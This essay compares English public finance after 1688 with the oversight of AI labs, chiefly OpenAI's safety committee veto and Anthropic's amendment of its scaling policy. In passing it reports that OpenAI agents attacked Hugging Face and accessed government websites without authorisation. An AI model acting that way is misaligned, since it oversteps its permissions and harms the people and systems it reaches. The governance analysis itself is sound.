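The dual key in Bosnia made a threat harder to carry out, but a second veto may also make a promise more believable. The best-known argument for this comes from the history of English government debt. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William of Orange took the throne from James II and accepted new limits on royal power. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. North and Weingast (1989) argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* that this made the Crown's promises to lenders credible for the first time, and that lenders lent far more as a result.

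A promise not to default requires action as well as restraint, because somebody has to raise the money to repay the loan.

### Lending to a Stuart king

Seventeenth-century lenders could not count on the courts to make a king repay. Kings could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuarts removed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 without the lenders' agreement and did not repay the loan until 1628.

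The later Stuarts borrowed more successfully until 1672, when Charles II's government suspended payment on more than a million pounds of short-term debt in the "Stop of the Exchequer". The government converted the creditors' notes into long-term loans, and the Crown still owed much of the interest on those loans in 1688.

A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast thought this reason failed when lenders most needed it, during a major war, because a king who may soon lose his throne cares little about the terms of future loans. A reputation for repaying is also worth less to a king who finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

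Before 1688, Parliament could already veto new taxes, though the king sometimes collected customs duties without its consent. But it could not stop him from defaulting on his debts. When Parliament withheld money to win limits on his power, he looked harder for other ways to get it.

### What Parliament gained

After the Revolution, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and the Crown had less income of its own. Parliament could also veto spending and audit the accounts. The king lost the special courts that had enforced his proclamations, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Each of these changes removed a way for the Crown to act without Parliament's consent. Parliament had also removed two kings within living memory, which gave later monarchs reason to respect the arrangement.

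North and Weingast also asked why Parliament would not cheat lenders itself. They answered that Parliament represented people with wealth to protect and, like the Crown, could not act alone. The Crown had to propose any expenditure before Parliament could authorise it, and independent courts could resist both the Crown and Parliament.

In return for its new powers, Parliament agreed to give the government enough tax revenue. Parliament also began to pass a tax for each new long-term loan, and the proceeds had to go towards the interest, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay it. In 1698 the government added a separate fund in case those taxes fell short.

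These taxes changed what happened when the king and Parliament disagreed, as well as the number of vetoes. Suppose that in a bad year there is a 50% chance that the king prefers paying his lenders to defaulting and a 70% chance that Parliament does, and that they decide independently. If payment requires a new tax, lenders are paid only when both want to pay, which is 35% of the time. If an existing tax already covers the interest and both must agree to divert it, lenders lose out only when both prefer default, which is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the time. A king who could decide alone would pay them 50% of the time, so Parliament's veto hurts lenders under the first arrangement and protects them under the second.

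### How lenders responded

The figures that North and Weingast collected show an abrupt rise in borrowing and a much slower fall in its price:

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on loans at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | 6–30% (short-term only) |
| 1695 | £6.2 million | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% (March 1694) |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
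| 1710 | £9.8 million | £21.4 million | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £5.6 million | £51.4 million | 4% (1728), 3% (1731) |

The debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years, from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. William's war with France had increased demand for loans, which on its own would have raised interest rates. Rates fell instead, so North and Weingast inferred that lenders saw much less risk.

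The growth in debt is stronger evidence than the drop in interest rates from 14% to 8%. The king assented to loans at both rates in the same month. The 8% loan founded the Bank of England, and its subscribers accepted the lower rate partly because they also gained the right to issue banknotes. The gap between the two rates is therefore a poor measure of trust in the Crown.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, tested the argument against British borrowing from 1690 to 1790. They found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection of property. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

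Interest rates in London had also been falling before Parliament gained its veto. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to show that its borrowing costs fell in step with Amsterdam's and briefly reached 4% in 1680. After 1688, rates in the two cities moved apart until the 1730s. Some of the long decline that North and Weingast credited to the constitution may therefore have been part of a wider European trend.

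But the Corporation's accounts also show the limits of interest rates as a measure of credibility. A low rate means that lenders expect repayment, but they can be wrong. Three years after borrowing at 4%, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt because it had run short of money while rebuilding the city after the Great Fire.

Lenders may also be slow to trust a veto they have never seen used. Sussman and Yafeh (2000), in *Institutions, reforms and country risk lessons from Japanese government debt*, studied Japanese bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914. Investors did not respond immediately to most of Japan's new institutions, but they saw significantly less risk in lending to Japan after it joined the gold standard. It was far easier for a foreign investor to check whether Japan was still exchanging its currency for gold than to judge how its new institutions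 would behave in a crisis.

Other historians accept that 1688 mattered but doubt that binding the king to his promises was the main reason. Cox (2011), in *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility*, treated the kings' broken promises as a symptom and argued that the central reform was to hold royal advisers to account for the results of the Crown's policies. On this view, the Revolution worked less by blocking bad decisions than by holding advisers responsible for them afterwards.

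### Why more vetoes protect bad policies too

Political scientists call a person or institution that can block a change in policy a veto player. In the theory, which George Tsebelis did most to develop, each player accepts only changes it prefers to the current policy, so adding a player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it.

Suppose a tax on landowners pays 50% of the interest on the national debt. The king would like it to pay 40%, the House of Commons 30% and the House of Lords 70%. The king and the Commons would agree to cut the share to 40%, but the Lords would refuse any cut. The Lords' veto makes lenders who rely on the land tax safer, but it would also keep the tax in place if it were ruining farmers. If the Lords wanted exactly what the Commons wanted, requiring their consent would change nothing, as with the perfectly correlated veto holders in the earlier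 arithmetic.

Vetoes can also make a broken promise hard to repair. In 1711 Parliament approved a scheme that pushed holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. The law did not formally compel them, but it offered no other way to get repaid. Reversing it would have required the Crown, the Lords and the Commons to agree, so any of the three could have blocked a reversal with the same veto that had earlier protected creditors.

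Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepted that more vetoes should make repayment more credible on average, because vetoes tend to preserve existing policy. But he pointed out that a government can default without deciding to. If revenue collapses and the government must raise taxes or cut spending to keep paying, one veto holder who refuses both is enough to cause a default.

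### Landowners, lenders and Whigs

Stasavage also questioned whether Parliament was a natural ally of the Crown's lenders. Only about one in seven members of the Commons belonged to the "monied" interest (London financiers and the like). Most members owned land, and a default would have let them cut their own taxes. If each had voted on default as a separate issue and for his own short-term gain, Parliament's veto would have done little to protect lenders.

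His explanation is that lenders belonged to a coalition, the Whig party, with landowners who wanted toleration for Protestant dissenters, a Protestant succession and war against France. Whig landowners supported repayment, and the financiers supported the landowners' aims. Party discipline sustained this bargain. One study of voting records found that more than 85% of members of the Commons never crossed party lines. When the Whigs controlled the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they voted to raise the land tax, although most of them were landowners.

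If this is right, the government's credit should have depended on which party held the vetoes, and the record from 1701 to 1715 broadly fits. The government borrowed at low rates from 1701 to 1709, when the Whigs controlled the House of Lords and, from 1708, the Commons as well. In 1710 Queen Anne appointed a Tory ministry and the Tories won the Commons in a landslide. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government soon had to pay noticeably more for long-term loans, even though the Whigs held the Lords until 1712 and Parliament's formal powers had not changed. North and Weingast's selection of loans does not show this rise because it includes none between 1707 and 1721.

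England had been at war since 1702, under both Whigs and Tories, so war alone cannot explain the jump in rates in 1710. The fall after 1715 is harder to interpret because the Whigs had returned to power but the war had also ended. Stasavage tried to separate these influences with a regression on loans from 1690 to 1730, controlling for the amount borrowed, inflation, the use of lotteries to attract buyers and a general downward trend. He estimated that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. He had few loans to work with and does not list war among his controls, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

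In France, an adviser who knew the country well expected a second body to make repayment less likely. When Louis XIV died in 1715, leaving a fiscal crisis, the duc de Saint-Simon suggested that the Regent summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614. This would have been a step towards the English system, but Saint-Simon wanted the assembly to approve a default. He expected deputies from the provinces to choose bankruptcy over new taxes, because the king's creditors were mostly Paris financiers, and their choice would spare the Regent the blame. The Regent defaulted without summoning them, so we can't know how they would have voted.

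The effect of a veto therefore depends on whose interests its holder shares. The holder need not be a lender, since in England Whig landowners protected lenders whose support they needed on other matters. Such protection lasts only as long as the coalition between the two groups.

### Removing a veto holder

A veto holder with the right interests is still of little use if the person it restrains can remove it. The Stuart kings dismissed judges, and in the 1680s they also issued new charters to towns to control who sat in Parliament. North and Weingast report that the rechartered towns then returned 104 members, only one of whom was a Whig. Parliament kept its formal powers, but few of its members would still have used them against the Crown.

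The settlement of 1688 made such removals much harder, though not impossible. When the Tories won the Commons in 1710, the Whigs still had a majority in the Lords. Anne ended that majority in 1712 by creating twelve Tory peers, without removing any Whigs. An AI company could likewise overturn the majority on a safety committee by adding members.

Lenders also had to consider that the new regime might be overthrown. According to Stasavage, people at the time believed that if the Pretender, James II's exiled son, took the throne, he would renounce every public debt incurred since 1688. That fear gave lenders a reason to charge higher interest even if they fully trusted the sitting Parliament, and it may partly explain the slow decline in rates that Sussman and Yafeh found.

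The Bank of England strengthened lenders' protection. More and more payments to the government passed through it, so it could cut off money if the government stopped paying its debts. But Parliament had created the Bank and could have abolished it. Stasavage argued that handing a task to a separate body makes a promise more credible only if someone who would defend that body can veto changes to its powers. Between 1701 and 1708 the Whigs lacked a majority in the Commons, but their strength in the Lords was probably enough to protect the Bank, and the government borrowed cheaply.

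France tried a national bank without such a defender. The Scottish financier John Law, who believed that an absolute ruler could borrow more cheaply than one with limited powers, opened it in 1716. The bank did well at first, but the Regent could close it whenever he liked, so Law had to keep him satisfied. From 1719 it printed far too many notes, some of which the Regent gave to courtiers. Prices in Paris rose 70% between August 1719 and September 1720, which wiped out much of the real value of the king's debts. Law had to flee the country when the bank collapsed.

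## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that it would not release a new model if a committee of the nonprofit that controls it vetoed the release. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, which gives the committee an outside protection that John Law's bank in France lacked. The committee's chair has testified that it asked for delays to two models. But OpenAI has disclosed so little about how the committee works that outsiders can't easily tell how much its veto adds to the company's promise not to release unsafe models.

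### Two earlier tests of divided control

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, shared a safety board that was supposed to approve new models before deployment. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

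Microsoft could do this because it already had the model and could run its tests without any help from the safety board, whereas a British crew could not properly launch a Thor missile without an American officer's key. A veto that exists only in an agreement depends on the other party remembering, or choosing, to ask.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it could do without anyone else's consent. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

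Nobody had a formal veto over the chief executive's dismissal, but the board could not run an AI company without staff. Employees and Microsoft together therefore had something close to a veto, and they used it to overturn the dismissal. They would probably have less power over a decision not to act, such as a safety committee's refusal to allow a release, because employees would find waiting easier to accept than losing their chief executive.

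### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and AI policy advocates, explains that the nonprofit would have funded work in areas such as health care and education but would not have overseen AI safety. The attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan, then agreed not to object to a revised version in return for about twenty commitments.

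Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls this committee a "critical decision maker" on safety for the whole enterprise.

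The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's two organisations to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds for release. It can therefore be stricter than OpenAI's own safety policy, but nothing in the memorandum lets it approve a release that the policy forbids.

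When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits. The same rule applies to the safety committee, so a member who wants to hold back a profitable model has a legal answer to any investor who complains.

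However, a director can favour a quick release without thinking about profit. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has suggested that broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe. A director who believes this could approve a risky model for the sake of the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. This change did not by itself alter what directors must consider, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

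The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair under the new structure.

The committee already had most of these powers. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. He left it later that year. In early 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a committee that could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. So before the attorneys general finished their review, the committee had moved from advising the board to holding something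 like a right of consent. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports Kolter saying that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing authority.

The agreements made that authority harder to withdraw. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the California attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes about it. England's lenders gained the same kind of protection when the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan.

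The Foundation can still change the committee's authority without the attorney general's approval, though it must give him advance notice of any material change. Abolishing the power to halt releases would contradict the memorandum, but a subtler change might not. The memorandum also does not limit how many members the Foundation can add to the committee, so the Foundation could overturn a majority it disagreed with, much as Queen Anne did in the House of Lords.

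| Decision | Whose agreement it needs under the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The company's and, in effect, the committee's |
| Holding a model back | Either one's |
| Pausing or resuming training | The company's; the committee's power is unclear |
| Ending the memorandum | The Foundation's and the California attorney general's |

For releases, this is close to the best arrangement in the earlier arithmetic, because either body can hold a model back on its own. The company does not need the committee's permission to stop, so the committee's veto should not weaken a promise to stop.

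### What happens if the committee says nothing

The memorandum gives the committee both a right to approve releases and a power to halt them. If the committee must approve each model, a model stays unreleased until the committee agrees, whereas if it can only halt a release, the company can go ahead until the committee objects.

Suppose the company would release an unsafe model 30% of the time, and the committee would independently let it through 30% of the time if it studied the model properly. But its members are busy and study only 60% of models. If the company must hold a model back when the committee doesn't respond, an unsafe model gets out about 5% of the time. If the company may release it instead, the figure rises to about 17%.

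The contract that would settle whether the committee can stop a release is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026. Kolter has spoken in court of a "final review", which also suggests that the committee considers each important model before release. But he told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays", which sounds more like a right to object.

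### Two requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore could not verify that the committee was willing to block one.

More details emerged in May 2026 from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models in many other cases by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

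This is the best public evidence that the veto is real. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he did so in court. The coalition, which often criticizes OpenAI, counted the company as compliant on this point.

We don't know from the testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. To learn which, we would need a case where the committee refused a model that managers badly wanted to release, perhaps because a competitor was about to overtake them, but there is no public record of one. The committee could also have an effect that isn't recorded, if managers do more safety work before submitting a model because they expect hard questions.

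### How independent the committee is

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation might not be supervising the company as independently as the agreements intended. Kolter was then the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other three members of his committee in late 2025 sat on both boards. The mission-only rule covers their safety decisions, but they spend much of their time on a board that must also consider revenue and investors. If they come to think like that board, the committee's veto will add little.

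The Foundation also has money at stake. Its shares in the company were worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition warned in 2025 that this deadline could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids members to consider such gains, but nobody can check whether they do.

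Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards in July 2026. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics, Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's first members. These ties don't prove that anyone put profit ahead of safety, but they give outsiders less reason to assume that the two boards would disagree.

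OpenAI has partly answered the complaint about overlapping boards. The memorandum required it to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

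Christiano seems more likely than most directors to withhold consent. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable, but he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem.

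If nobody else joined or left, the committee now has five members, two of whom, Christiano and Kolter, serve only the Foundation. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rule. If approval takes a simple majority, those two cannot block a model without persuading at least one colleague who is also a company director.

Not For Private Gain also doubted that part-time directors could keep up with the work. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about the amount. So if the committee is short of staff, either the Foundation's board has not asked for enough or the company is not honouring the agreement.

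During the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as a supervisor, though Taylor may only have meant that the Foundation does no research. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it described the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

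OpenAI has also not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The coalition asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and what the committee knew about warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. What the committee knew before the attack matters more for the veto, because the committee cannot refuse something that nobody has told it about. Similarly, UN officers in Sarajevo discouraged requests for air support at Srebrenica before their superiors could decide on them.

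### Who decided to pause in 2026

OpenAI made several costly decisions to stop or wait after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation.

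On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

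All the public accounts attribute these decisions to the company. Jain works for the company, not the Foundation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model. The committee may have requested any of these steps, approved them, or learned of them afterwards.

That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee. This general wording is weaker than a right of approval. It may be loose because it covers many routine decisions that no board committee would want to see, but it doesn't confirm that the committee must approve the important ones.

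If the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own, it kept its release promise without the committee's veto. That is encouraging, but the company was under unusual pressure. Its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House event on AI the next day, and the summer's incidents had made safety a public issue. A committee veto would matter more when the company is under less public pressure, the model's flaws are less obvious, and a competitor is close behind.

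The pauses were commitments to act, since somebody had to halt work already under way. The hypothesis predicts that a second veto weakens such commitments only if the second body must consent to the halt. The memorandum does not require the committee's consent to a pause, so OpenAI's experience is consistent with the hypothesis but does not test it.

The committee's consent could have been more useful when OpenAI restarted training. In September the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI itself judged when it had met its condition for resuming. If the committee had publicly agreed that the safeguards were ready, outsiders would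 have had a second opinion from people whom the agreements bar from considering profit.

OpenAI later wrote in an essay that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported. A company's promise is more believable if the company has kept it before when doing so hurt its business. But this pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI has not said how much it lost. In the same essay, the company argued for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. It thereby admitted that competition makes restraint harder, and the committee's veto does not restrain competitors.

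### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra may reveal more about the committee than its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out how dangerous a model's capabilities can be before the company has to add safeguards. The framework did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level, but OpenAI promised to update it before any model reached that level.

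By early September OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in cyber operations, meaning that the model could be exceptionally dangerous as a hacking tool. It began deploying Astra in the first days of that month. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet updated the framework. The coalition accused it of improvising safeguards when it should already have had standards to follow. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 18 August, when it said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework.

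The committee could have held Astra back until OpenAI had published the new standards. It may have examined the safeguards and found them good enough, which would have been a reasonable judgement. It may also have demanded changes that OpenAI has not disclosed. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee insisted on strong safeguards or approved whatever the company proposed.

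The committee's judgement matters more because parts of the framework may have little else to enforce them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks the policy. The coalition Not For Private Gain considers the newer policy narrower and weaker because it omits the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. If the coalition is right, OpenAI's strictest promises depend more than its others on the company's own restraint and on the committee.

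### The missing report and the lawsuit

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The coalition Not For Private Gain had found no such report by early September 2026, weeks before the deadline, and none seems to have appeared by the end of November. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had required safety measures or delayed a release. But the memorandum requires only evidence of progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

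California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power to get answers. When he accepted the restructuring, he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. In November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of giving his investigators little beyond what was already public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

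Bonta brought the case under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His willingness to sue should make OpenAI more careful about breaking the memorandum too. But the attack happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, before there was a release for the committee to halt.

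## Anthropic's scaling policy: a promise its author can amend

OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's written consent. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, had no such agreement when it rewrote its best-known safety promise. Since 2023 it had pledged not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew the pledge through an amendment procedure it had written itself.

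A company can break its scaling policy by releasing a model that the policy forbids, or it can amend the policy to permit the release. A committee that can veto releases guards against a forbidden release, but not against an amendment that permits it. Suppose an unsafe model is ready, and there is a 9% chance that management and the committee, who must both agree, would release it. If there were also an independent 20% chance that management could persuade the board to loosen the policy, the chance of release would rise to about 27%. If the committee could veto amendments too, and had a 30% chance of agreeing to this one, the chance of release would fall to about 14%.

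Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, activated in May 2025, include two-party authorisation for access to model weights. This is a small example of a veto that covers decisions but not the rule behind them. Under such a rule, an employee who wants access typically needs a second authorised person to approve it, so a thief or blackmailer needs the cooperation of two people. But neither employee can stop management from changing the access procedure. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) advises that developers whose AI can automate research will probably need controls that restrict even their chief executive. Anthropic recommended this to the whole industry and did not promise to follow it alone.

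### Who decides that a model may go ahead

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was an if-then commitment. It matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy.

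Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but changed how Anthropic would test whether it applied. The company raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequency. It also decided against having the board approve the evaluations in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. The board therefore lost a say in judging whether the pledge's condition had been met. The pledge remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

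Under version 3.0, Anthropic's staff assess the dangers of its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created the Trust to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority.

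The officer's approval is formally a second consent. But the officer works for the company the chief executive runs, so the two are less likely to disagree than two independent veto holders would be. The policy also has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | Must approve | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
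| Approving one that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a report (version 3.4) | No separate role stated | Consulted | Must approve |
| Amending the policy | Propose the change | Must approve | Consulted |

The Trust can veto a decision to go ahead only when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors' models already impose similar risks. A company in a hurry will find this argument tempting, so a second veto is sensible here. The trustees must also approve explicitly and cannot consent by failing to answer.

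However, management can influence whether the trustees can use this veto. They have it only when the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The trustees' approval also applies to a Risk Report, and Anthropic can release models between reports. If such a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has promised to publish a new analysis, but it did not say that the trustees must approve it.

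Later amendments gave the Trust more influence over information. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the trustees must approve the choice of outside reviewers and can demand a review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic also promised to brief them regularly on training, tests and safeguards. These rights make it harder for management to withhold information from the trustees, but they do not let the trustees stop an ordinary release.

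### Who could have blocked the change

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Version 2.2, which was in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, used the same procedure. The board could therefore have vetoed the change, and the trustees had a right to be consulted.

So the outside directors could have blocked the change if enough of them had voted against it. The trustees could have blocked it only indirectly, by having already elected directors who would refuse. Anthropic does not seem to have published how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, at least one board member defended the new approach, contrasting its flexible responses with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

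The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes hold because the crew have orders not to untie him, however much he begs. In Anthropic's case, the board could release the company from its policy, and the trustees could only tell the board not to.

Even a veto for the trustees would not have been permanent. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders would have to organise to do this, so a veto would still give some protection, but the people best placed to remove it would be those with money at stake.

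Anthropic promised to publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it took effect, so the public had no right to advance notice either.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy, it mainly argued that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together. If a careful company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research or help the public benefit from AI. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

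This argument also bears on credibility, because a company that believes its own pause would do harm has a reason to break the promise exactly when it applies, even if it cares nothing for profit. Its investors and customers will give it more reasons. Outsiders can foresee this, as the seller could in Schelling's house example. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If no company would keep a promise to stop alone, Anthropic gave up less protection than the wording of the old pledge suggests.

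Anthropic replaced the pledge with narrower promises that it thought it could keep. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means roughly able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The company will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own precautions are worse.

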